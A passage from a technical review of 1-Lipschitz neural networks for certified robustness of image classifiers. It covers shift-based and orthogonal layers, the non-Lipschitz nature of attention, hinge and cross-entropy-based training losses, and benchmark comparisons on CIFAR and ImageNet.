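Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that acts directly on a convolution's kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore uses no learned kernels. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it moves some channels by one pixel, wrapping around at the edges. One block computes

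$$\beta\text{-Abs}\left(M R^\top S\left(R(X + p)\right) + b\right),$$

where X is now the block's input. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, p is a learned value for each position, and b is a bias. The shift S moves a sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The activation β-Abs takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels, 75% by default, and leaves the rest unchanged.

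The block is 1-Lipschitz because the orthogonal matrices preserve length, S only rearranges numbers, and the absolute value never increases a difference. The block also preserves gradient length, since every slope of β-Abs is 1 or −1. With β = ½ and an extra rotation before and after it, β-Abs is equivalent to MaxMin, because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2. After the last block, the network takes the $\ell_2$ norm of each channel over all pixels, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

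A theorem in the same paper motivates the shifts. It states that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The theorem as stated has an exception for very small images. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (−1, 2, 2)/3 preserves length, because its three shifted copies are perpendicular and each has length 1. The proof correctly shows that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries themselves add up to 1 or −1. Both facts hold for this kernel too, but they do not imply the proof's next step, equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

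The theorem is true if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k by k kernel, or 5 by 5 pixels for a 3 by 3 kernel. In one dimension, a length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more non-zero entries, we could shift it until the only non-zero entries that overlapped were the first of one copy and the last of the other. The inner product would then be the product of two non-zero numbers, which cannot be zero. The same argument works in two dimensions if we read the entries row by row.

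The theorem concerns convolutions that treat each channel separately. Convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP, can preserve length with larger kernels. LipNeXt's own operation $R^\top S R$ is also an orthogonal convolution of this kind, with a kernel that covers a pixel and its four neighbours. Without the shift $S$, $R^\top R$ would cancel and no information would pass between pixels before the final pooling. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

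LipNeXt can train in 16-bit arithmetic because it needs only ordinary matrix multiplications and shifts. BRONet, which uses block reflectors, cannot take full advantage of low-precision hardware because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On the same type of machine, Hu and colleagues report that one pass through ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet model with 86 million.

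### Why attention is different

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens and combine them by attention. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, up to a linear map. Standard attention computes the weights by taking the token's dot product with every token and applying the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Standard attention is not Lipschitz because the scores are products of the input with itself. The softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is ½.

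Two tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show this. Let their values be q and t, and set all learned weights to 1. The scores for the first token are q² and qt, so its output is

$$p\,q + (1-p)\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q(q - t)}}.$$

At q = 0, both tokens get a weight of ½. A small change in q shifts the weights at a rate of t/4, and the values being averaged are t apart. The slope of the output with respect to q is therefore ½ + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. Because the slope grows without bound as t increases, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

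Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, such as images with limited pixel values. However, the upper bounds that Luo and colleagues collect grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens, so they give small certified radii.

One remedy is to replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the scores become 0 and −(q − t)². A distant token then gets almost no weight, and the slope with respect to q never exceeds about 1.3, whatever the value of t. In general, the Lipschitz constant is finite only if both tokens in a comparison pass through the same weights before the distance is taken. Even then, the known bound gets worse as the sequence grows.

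LipsFormer also changes the other parts of the transformer. It compares tokens by a scaled cosine similarity and gives the residual connections adjustable weights. It replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean, because dividing each token by the standard deviation of its entries amplifies changes without limit when the entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

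## Which training loss makes a 1-Lipschitz network accurate and robust?

A 1-Lipschitz network can have any decision boundary, so the training loss largely determines which boundary it learns and how large its score margins become. An ordinary network can lower most classification losses by scaling up its weights, which enlarges all its scores. The Lipschitz constraint prevents this, and a larger margin on one input often means a smaller margin on another.

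### The Wasserstein critic as a classifier

A Wasserstein GAN trains an image generator alongside a critic, a Lipschitz-constrained network that maximises the difference between its mean scores on real and generated images. This difference estimates $W_1$. A critic trained on two classes instead can be used as a classifier. Adding a constant to its scores leaves the difference in means unchanged, so training doesn't set a threshold between the classes. Serrurier and colleagues therefore subtract the midpoint between the two classes' mean scores and classify by the sign of the result.

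The critic minimises the linear loss from the section on risk. Béthune and colleagues show that the critic is also the most robust classifier if robustness is measured by the average of y f(x). In this average, the certified radius counts as positive for correctly classified inputs and negative for misclassified ones.

The critic can still be a poor classifier. Serrurier's group trained one on the two-moons data, which consist of two interlocking crescents. A curve can separate the crescents, but the critic's scores for the two classes overlapped, so no threshold on the score could separate the classes. Maximising the difference in means spreads the scores out but doesn't prevent this overlap.

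The alternating machine readings from the section on risk show the same problem. Faulty machines read 0 with probability 60% and 2 with probability 40%, while sound machines read 1 or 3 with equal probability. The optimal critic is −x plus a constant. Its best threshold gives an error rate of 20%, and the midpoint between the class means gives 45%. If we extend the pattern to 50 faulty and 50 sound readings with nearly equal weights, even the best threshold can have an error rate of about 49%. Béthune and colleagues prove in general that, even when the classes do not overlap, the error of every optimal critic can be arbitrarily close to one half.

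### Adding a hinge penalty

Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a classification penalty. Their hinge-regularised Kantorovich–Rubinstein (hKR) loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f - \mathbb{E}_P f + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\max\big(0,\, m - y f(x)\big).$$

The first two terms sum to the negative of the difference between the two classes' mean scores, so their sum falls as the mean scores move apart. The third term penalises every input whose score margin is below m, including every misclassified input. The weight λ sets how much this shortfall adds to the loss. The theory uses m = 1, but changing m only changes the scale.

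The loss gives the Wasserstein critic when λ = 0. If λ is very large, the hinge term dominates, and inputs with margins above m have almost no influence. The hinge loss alone also produces the critic if the classes are equally common and m is larger than every margin, because the loss is then linear.

In the alternating example, the error-free score gives every reading a margin of ½. With m = ½, this score has no hinge penalty and a difference in means of 1, so its hKR loss is −1. The best version of the critic, −x + ½, has a difference in means of 1.2 but an average hinge penalty of 0.4, so its loss is −1.2 + 0.4λ. The error-free score has the lower loss when λ exceeds ½.

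### The hKR loss as a transport problem

Minimising the hKR loss is also a transport problem, but the plan may move more mass than the classes contain. For equally common classes, the penalty on a positive input with score f equals the largest value of s(m − f) for s between 0 and λ/2. We can interpret s as extra mass at that input. The lowest hKR loss is then the negative of

$$\min_{\pi} \int \big(\|x - z\| - 2m\big)\, d\pi(x, z) + 2m,$$

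where π must use between 1 and 1 + λ/2 times the original mass at every input. Extra mass on a pair closer than 2m lowers the total, so the plan gives more weight to the pairs that are hardest to classify. Serrurier and colleagues' printed theorem has the opposite sign on the mass terms, but their proof supports the sign used here.

In the alternating example, the ordinary plan has to move 10% of the mass from 0 to 3. The relaxed plan can replace this long move with two short ones, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. This requires 20% more mass at 1 and 25% more at 2. The 25% increase is possible when λ/2 is at least 0.25, which gives the same threshold of λ = ½.

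Serrurier's group also proves that if the optimal plan has a density, some optimal score has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Along the line from an input to its partner in the plan, the score changes by exactly the distance travelled, so it changes at the maximum rate allowed at every point on the line. If the partner's score has the opposite sign, the line reaches the boundary at a distance of exactly |f(x)|, so the certificate is exact. They use gradient-norm-preserving layers because of this result.

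According to another of their theorems, any minimiser of the hKR loss has zero hinge loss if every positive input is more than 2m from every negative one. Such a score would classify every input correctly and certify a radius of m. The theorem allows any λ ≥ 0, but the alternating example contradicts it. When m is just below ½, the classes in that example satisfy the condition, yet the minimiser makes errors whenever λ is below ½. The proof does not account for extra mass shortening other moves.

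The weight λ may need to be large when the difficult inputs are rare. Suppose 99% of faulty machines read 0 and 1% read 2, while 1% of sound machines read 1 and 99% read 3. The error-free score has the lowest loss only if λ exceeds 196. With a smaller λ, misclassifying one or both of the rare groups lowers the loss, because the difference in means grows by more than the penalty for the errors.

### The first hKR experiments

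In 2021, Serrurier and colleagues compared the hKR loss with other defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where the task was to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. For each dataset, all classifiers had the same layer sizes. Three used gradient-norm-preserving layers and differed only in their loss, which was hKR, hinge or cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class). The main hKR setting was a hinge weight of 50 and a margin of 1. The other baselines were adversarial training and a 1-Lipschitz ReLU network similar to a Parseval network.

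They first attacked 2,000 test images per dataset with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that alters a prediction, and then combined several attacks on 500 images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hKR networks were more robust than both the cross-entropy networks and hinge networks with the same margin. The table gives the CelebA accuracies in per cent. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, and the Carlini–Wagner attack optimises both the size of the change and its effect.

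| Training method | No attack | Worst of three attacks, radius 2 | FGSM, radius 5 | PGD, radius 5 | Carlini–Wagner, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 32.1 | 83.0 | 61.4 | 13.2 |
| Hinge | 97.2 | 80.8 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 29.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.5 | 79.0 | 43.9 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| hKR | 96.1 | 87.4 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 56.4 |

The hKR network's clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower than the hinge network's, but it was much more robust at radius 5. Attacks on it also made visible changes to the relevant part of the image, such as erasing glasses or drawing marks around the eyes.

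These figures are empirical, and the attacks may not have been at full strength. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, yet it was weaker against the hKR and cross-entropy networks at radius 5. The method also scales its convolutions by an average factor that does not strictly bound their Lipschitz constant. Finally, the experiment used one or two margins per loss, and cross-entropy has its own setting that can change the result.

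### Temperature and margin as settings

For two classes, cross-entropy with temperature τ is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}}.$$

Most software uses τ = 1. This choice matters less for an ordinary network, which can enlarge its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that if an unconstrained network's cross-entropy tends to zero on a training set with both labels, its Lipschitz constant tends to infinity. In their MNIST experiment, the largest spectral norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores freely, so τ affects which inputs influence training.

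The loss falls at a rate of $\tau/(1 + e^{\tau y f(x)})$ as the score margin $y f(x)$ rises. The table compares this rate for two correctly classified inputs, one with a margin of 0.1 and the other with a margin of 1.

| Temperature τ | Gradient at margin 0.1 | Gradient at margin 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0498 | 0.0475 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.00045 | about 5,900 |

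At τ = 0.1, both inputs have almost equal influence. The loss is close to log 2 − τ y f(x)/2, which is linear in the score, so training approaches the Wasserstein critic. At τ = 10, the input with the larger margin has almost no influence, and training concentrates on inputs that are misclassified or close to the boundary. This favours accuracy on the training data, though Béthune and colleagues warn that a very high temperature can cause overfitting. A smaller hinge margin m, or a larger weight on the hinge term in the hKR loss, moves training in the same direction.

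Some papers divide the scores by the temperature instead of multiplying them by it, which reverses its effect. The effect of τ also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1, distances and possible margins are 256 times larger, so the same τ acts like a much higher temperature.

Béthune and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network, pixel values from 0 to 1 and no data augmentation. The accuracies below are percentages, and the radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm.

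| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under PGD, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |

Clean accuracy rises with temperature throughout, but the temperature with the highest certified accuracy falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the radius grows.

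The last two columns also show that a higher temperature loosens the certificate. As τ rises from 1 to 4, certified accuracy at 108/255 falls from 29.3% to 13.1%, while accuracy under attack rises from 40.4% to 44.3%. This is probably because at high temperatures the loss hardly changes once an input is safely classified, so training does little to make the score keep rising with distance from the boundary. The certificate then underestimates that distance, as it did for the capped score in the first section. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

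Another experiment, on Fashion-MNIST, varied the temperature τ during training. Two networks that started at τ = 1 and τ = 4 and finished at τ = 2 reached about 77% validation accuracy and made the same prediction on 93.5% of validation images. The final temperature seemed to matter much more than the starting one, so a gradual schedule might replace separate training runs for each value. Larger networks had higher accuracy and a larger average certified radius.

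### Losses that target a chosen radius

To certify as many inputs as possible at a fixed radius ε, we can include ε in the loss. For a score vector with Lipschitz constant L, a correct prediction is certified at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2Lε.

- **Lipschitz-margin training** adds √2Lε to every score except the true class's before computing cross-entropy, as described earlier. Brau and colleagues note that Prach and Lampert added a temperature to this loss, which raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered clean accuracy.
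- **GloRo** adds an extra class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. The extra class has the highest score exactly when the network cannot certify its prediction. Cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, therefore trains the network to be both correct and certifiable.
- **EMMA** adjusts the offsets separately for each input during training. According to Brau and colleagues, this concentrates the robustness requirement on the rival class that is currently closest, instead of applying it equally to all rivals.

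All three end in cross-entropy, so the loss keeps falling as the margin of a certified input grows. The scale of the scores determines how quickly this effect fades.

The table compares losses on three inputs to a two-class classifier whose margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At the target radius of 0.2, the inputs with margins of 0.3 and 1 are certified, and the input with a margin of 0.1 is not yet certified. The table gives the gradient on each certified input as a percentage of the gradient on the uncertified one.

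| Loss | Margin 0.3 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, m = 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| hKR, m = 0.2, λ = 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 90% | 57% |
| Lipschitz-margin training, τ = 1 | 90% | 59% |
| GloRo, τ = 1 | 93% | 67% |
| Lipschitz-margin training, τ = 10 | 37% | 0.05% |

At τ = 1, adding the target radius hardly changes the balance between certified and uncertified inputs, because the logistic function in cross-entropy varies over several units, while the relevant margins are a few tenths.

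Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, made this mismatch their main criticism of earlier losses. They argue that limiting the Lipschitz constant compresses the scores, but a logistic function of fixed width ignores the compression and leaves inputs too close to the boundary. Their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) divides the score by the network's Lipschitz bound K and matches the width of the logistic function to the target radius. For two classes, the probability assigned to the true class during training is

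$$h\!\left(\frac{y f(x)/K - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\log\big((1-p)/p\big)},$$

where h is the logistic function and p is a chosen small probability. An input on the boundary gets probability p, an input with a certified radius of ε gets ½, and an input with a certified radius of 2ε gets 1 − p. Losch and colleagues call p the slack, because a larger p reduces the penalty on inputs inside the margin.

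With ε = 0.2 and p = 0.001, the two entries in the table would be 3% and practically zero. For a 1-Lipschitz network, K is 1 and CLL is the same as cross-entropy with an offset of ε and a temperature of 1/σ, here about 35. CLL thus gives a rule for choosing the temperature, which Béthune and colleagues tuned by hand. CLL also works when K is not fixed in advance, with a small penalty on K² to keep K from growing too large.

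On two-moons data with a gap of 0.3 between the classes, CLL classified and certified every point at the largest possible radius. GloRo left some points inside the margin, and its boundary became almost a straight line when the target radius was too large.

### Limiting the effort spent on certified inputs

Singla and colleagues instead rewarded large margins directly. Their certificate regularisation subtracts γ max(0, M) from the cross-entropy loss, where M is the score margin and γ is a constant. A correctly classified input therefore contributes a gradient of at least γ in magnitude with respect to M, however large its margin becomes, but the added term contributes no gradient for misclassified inputs.

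*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* criticises this regularisation term for two reasons. The term's gradient jumps when an input changes from misclassified to correctly classified. The term can also dominate training, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as margins grow but the term's gradient does not.

The paper that introduced BRONet proposes the logit annealing loss instead. This loss puts less weight on enlarging margins that are already well above the target, so that training can improve the margins of other inputs. The paper justifies it with a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The theorem gives a lower bound on a margin loss, and this bound is higher for networks with less capacity. If a Lipschitz network cannot give every input a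 large margin, training should enlarge margins where doing so certifies the most inputs.

This differs from the hKR loss, whose linear term gives certified inputs the same gradient regardless of margin. The better loss depends on the goal. Increasing the margin of an input already certified at a fixed radius does not raise certified accuracy at that radius, but it can improve robustness to larger attacks, which may explain the hKR network's advantage at radius 5 on CelebA.

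### Separating the loss from the architecture

Béthune and colleagues trained one small CIFAR-10 architecture many times, varying the settings of the hinge, hKR and cross-entropy losses. Changing a loss's settings moved the network along a Pareto front, where higher clean accuracy came with lower certified accuracy. With suitable settings, a small network reached 88.2% clean accuracy, so they attribute the poor accuracy that others had reported at least partly to the default temperature.

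They conclude that comparing methods fairly requires the whole front, not one run per method. By that standard, we cannot tell from the earlier comparison on CelebA how much of the hKR network's advantage came from the form of the loss and how much from its settings. Serrurier and three of his co-authors on the hKR paper also worked on this later study.

Their experiment with random CIFAR-100 labels, described earlier, suggests that the choice of loss can affect robustness even when accuracy is the same. They trained the same architecture with cross-entropy (temperature τ = 256) and with hKR (hinge weight 256 and m = 36/255), and both networks fitted almost all the labels. At a radius of 36/255, the certified share of training images was 91% with hKR and only 38% with cross-entropy. However, a lower temperature might have improved the cross-entropy result.

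Losch and colleagues replaced only the loss in other researchers' training methods, using their published code where available. They report that CLL raised certified accuracy by several percentage points while maintaining or improving clean accuracy. This need not contradict the trade-off that Béthune's group found, because a network trained with poorly chosen settings can lie below the front and improve in both respects. Testing whether CLL does more than choose a better temperature would require tuning the offset and temperature of the original losses equally carefully.

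The two groups also explain low accuracy differently. Losch and colleagues attribute it to decision functions that are too smooth, and the BRONet paper to limited capacity, while Béthune and colleagues deny that the Lipschitz constraint limits classification. These positions are compatible if we distinguish correct labels from large margins. A 1-Lipschitz network can fit any labelling of distinct inputs, but close pairs from opposite classes still limit its margins. If the loss requires larger margins than the data allow, misclassifying some inputs can lower the average loss, as in the example with rare readings.

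## How robust are Lipschitz networks on image benchmarks?

Papers on 1-Lipschitz networks report both clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy, because training can trade the first for the second. They usually report certified accuracy at $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues add a radius of 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing.

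These radii are small. An attacker with a budget of 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image, the same budget allows a change of only 0.65 of a step per coordinate, and 108/255 allows about two steps. For an ImageNet photograph, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels and so having 150,528 coordinates, a radius of 1 allows 0.66 of a step per coordinate, about as much as 36/255 does on CIFAR.

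Even so, ordinary networks can fail at these distances. The ResNet-56 described earlier changed its prediction within 0.07, which is half of 36/255.

### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The Cayley, AOL and SLL networks are named after their layers. "Generated" means that training also used synthetic images generated by a diffusion model. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images.

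| Data set | Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley Large (2021) | 21M | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| | AOL Large (2022) | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | SLL X-Large (2023) | 236M | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
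| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cayley Large (2021) | 21M | No | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| | SLL X-Large (2023) | 236M | No | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
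| | LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL X-Large (2023) | 1.1B | No | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | BRONet (2025) | 75M | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| | BRONet (2025) | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

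On CIFAR-10 without generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 61.4% to 73.2% in five years. Accuracy at 108/255 did not rise as steadily, and the AOL and SLL networks still have the highest scores there without generated images. AOL and SLL both beat LipNeXt on a CIFAR-10 score in the figures from Hu and colleagues, who nevertheless name AOL as the only earlier network to do so.

AOL and SLL have much lower clean accuracy, so the two groups of networks lie at different points of the trade-off that Béthune and colleagues describe, and neither group is better at every radius. The same trade-off appears within LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, the version with 64 million parameters has lower clean accuracy than the version with 256 million (81.5% against 85.0%) but certifies more images at a radius of 108/255 (45.9% against 43.3%).

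On the harder data sets, most failures at 36/255 are misclassifications. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt misclassifies 43.0% of ImageNet images and classifies another 15.8% correctly but cannot certify them. On CIFAR-10 the two shares are 15.0% and 11.8%, and the correct but uncertified share grows to 41.7% at 108/255.

Nearby images from different classes cannot explain these failures, at least on the training data. Dai and colleagues computed a lower bound on the error for CIFAR-10 training images, and it was still zero at a radius of 1, more than twice the radius of 108/255.

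### How much LipNeXt and BRONet improved on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by about three percentage points at 36/255 on ImageNet. Their comparison leaves out BRONet's result with generated images, 40.7%, which is only half a point below LipNeXt's 41.2%. LipNeXt did not use generated images but has more than 20 times as many parameters, so the two results do not show which design is better under equal conditions.

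At a radius of 1, their largest model certifies 22.4% of images and has a clean accuracy of 41.0%. This network was trained separately for the larger radius, and its clean accuracy is 16 points below that of the network in the table. It certifies about eight points more than LiResNet, an older residual design with 51 million parameters, which certified 14.2%. The comparison doesn't include a BRONet result at this radius.

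*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports an ablation of BRONet that starts from a LiResNet, which certifies 35.3% of ImageNet images at 36/255 without generated images. Changing the loss raises this to 36.6%, then replacing a learned downsampling layer with length-preserving pooling raises it to 37.1%, and adding the block reflector layers raises it to 37.6%. The new loss contributed more than the block reflector layers, although the contributions might differ if the changes were made in another order.

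Small differences between networks' scores can also arise by chance because test sets are finite. For a score of 70% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Networks tested on the same images share some of this error, so the margin for the difference between their scores can be smaller.

### Seven layers on one architecture

The published networks differ in size, loss and training time as well as in their layers. To compare the layers alone, Prach and colleagues put seven of them into the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss and optimiser. They trained four model sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Because they fixed the training time rather than the number of passes through the data, networks with slower layers trained on fewer images.

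For each combination of layer, size and data set, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out training images. The data sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a small selection of ImageNet classes with larger pictures than the others.

The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, in per cent, for whichever model size scored highest on each data set.

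| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

SOC ranks first on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because it achieves high certified accuracy with little time and memory. They suggest SOC if computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if predictions must be fast.

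The medium-sized models usually did best, because the largest ones completed fewer passes through the data in the same training time. Some runs failed. The largest BCOP model on Imagenette ended at 9.8% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, and CPL had numerical errors at one model size on CIFAR-100.

The controlled comparison ranks the methods differently from the published CIFAR-10 results. At 36/255, the published scores were 64.8% for SLL, 64.4% for CPL, 64.0% for AOL and 62.6% for SOC, which ranks first of these four in the controlled comparison. The published SOC network had 27 million parameters and the SLL network 236 million, so a ranking based on published scores partly reflects size and training.

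### Designs outside that comparison

The 2024 comparison came before the BRO layer and LipNeXt. Its main experiments also omit Sandwich layers, a 2023 design that builds the activation into the layer. The BRONet paper provides a newer comparison that changes only the main convolutional layers and keeps LiResNet's architecture, the logit annealing loss and the generated images the same.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, BRO certifies 78.3% of images, SOC 78.2%, ordinary convolutions with a Lipschitz penalty 78.1%, Cayley 77.7%, SLL 76.8%, Cholesky layers (which orthogonalise weights by a matrix factorisation) 76.6% and LOT 76.4%. These results span less than two points, compared with five in the experiments by Prach and colleagues.

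Memory limits made the newer comparison uneven. The LOT network had only two of these layers, the Cayley and Cholesky networks had six, and the others had twelve, so LOT's last place may reflect its depth. BRO's advantage over SOC is clearer in speed than in accuracy. In another architecture, with the widest networks tested on CIFAR-100, SOC took nearly eight times as long as BRO to process the test images.

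*LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) introduces another family of layers and compares it with Sandwich, SLL and orthogonal layers. Ranked by mean accuracy, Sandwich layers come first with an average rank of 2.0, and the better of two LDLT versions comes second with 2.7. Orthogonal layers and SLL both average 3.4. These ranks cannot be compared with the accuracies above because they do not measure how many more images a layer classifies correctly.

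### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The BRONet paper attacks the networks it certifies with AutoAttack, to see how much robustness the certificates miss. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that need no tuning for each network. Each cell below gives the certified accuracy of a medium-sized BRONet, followed by its accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The true robust accuracy on the test images lies between the two.

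| Data set | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 69.9 to 76.1 | 55.3 to 69.7 | 40.4 to 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3 | 40.0 to 47.3 | 28.7 to 41.0 | 19.4 to 35.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.0 | 29.2 to 36.3 | 19.7 to 31.7 | 12.3 to 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy grows from 6.2 points at a perturbation radius of 36/255 to 22.2 points at 108/255. For each image that withstands AutoAttack but is not certified, either the certificate is loose or AutoAttack missed an adversarial perturbation.

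The table also limits how loose the certificates can be. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of images have a certified radius of at least 36/255, and about 70% survive attacks of length 72/255. If misclassified images count as zero, the 30th percentile of the certified radius is therefore about 36/255, and the 30th percentile of the true distance to the boundary is at most about 72/255. At that percentile, the certificates are too small by a factor of at most about two. Interpolating between the tested radii gives a limit of about 2.2 for CIFAR-100 and 2.6 for Tiny-ImageNet. A stronger attack would lower these limits.

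The certificates are likely to be loose, because the margin may not shrink at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. The gradients of the two competing scores may not point in opposite directions, and the direction that reduces the margin fastest may change along the way.

Weak attacks probably account for a smaller part of the gap. Many attacks follow the gradient and fail when it vanishes, but BRONet's orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's length. This argument is indirect. A complete check of the images in the gap would settle the question but may be infeasible for networks this large.

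### Attacks in the maximum norm

Much of the work on adversarial training uses the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, whose radii are not directly comparable with $\ell_2$ radii. On a CIFAR image, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 443/255, about four times the largest radius in the usual $\ell_2$ test.

The BRONet paper also tests its larger CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The network keeps 68.8% accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. The paper compares these figures with published results for networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ certificates. Those networks use interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each unit can take under attack.

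| Network | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 2/255 | 81.6 | 68.8 | – |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| BRONet | 8/255 | 81.6 | 21.0 | – |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

Against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 2/255, BRONet does better under attack than STAPS but has a much weaker guarantee. Such a change can have an $\ell_2$ length of 111/255, so BRONet's $\ell_2$ certificate must have at least that radius to cover all of them. BRONet certifies only 42.5% of images at the smaller radius of 108/255, so its certificate can guarantee at most 42.5% against these changes, whereas STAPS guarantees 62.7%.

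For SABR at 8/255, certified and attacked accuracy differ by 0.4 points, so the network's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. However, its clean accuracy is only 52.0%.

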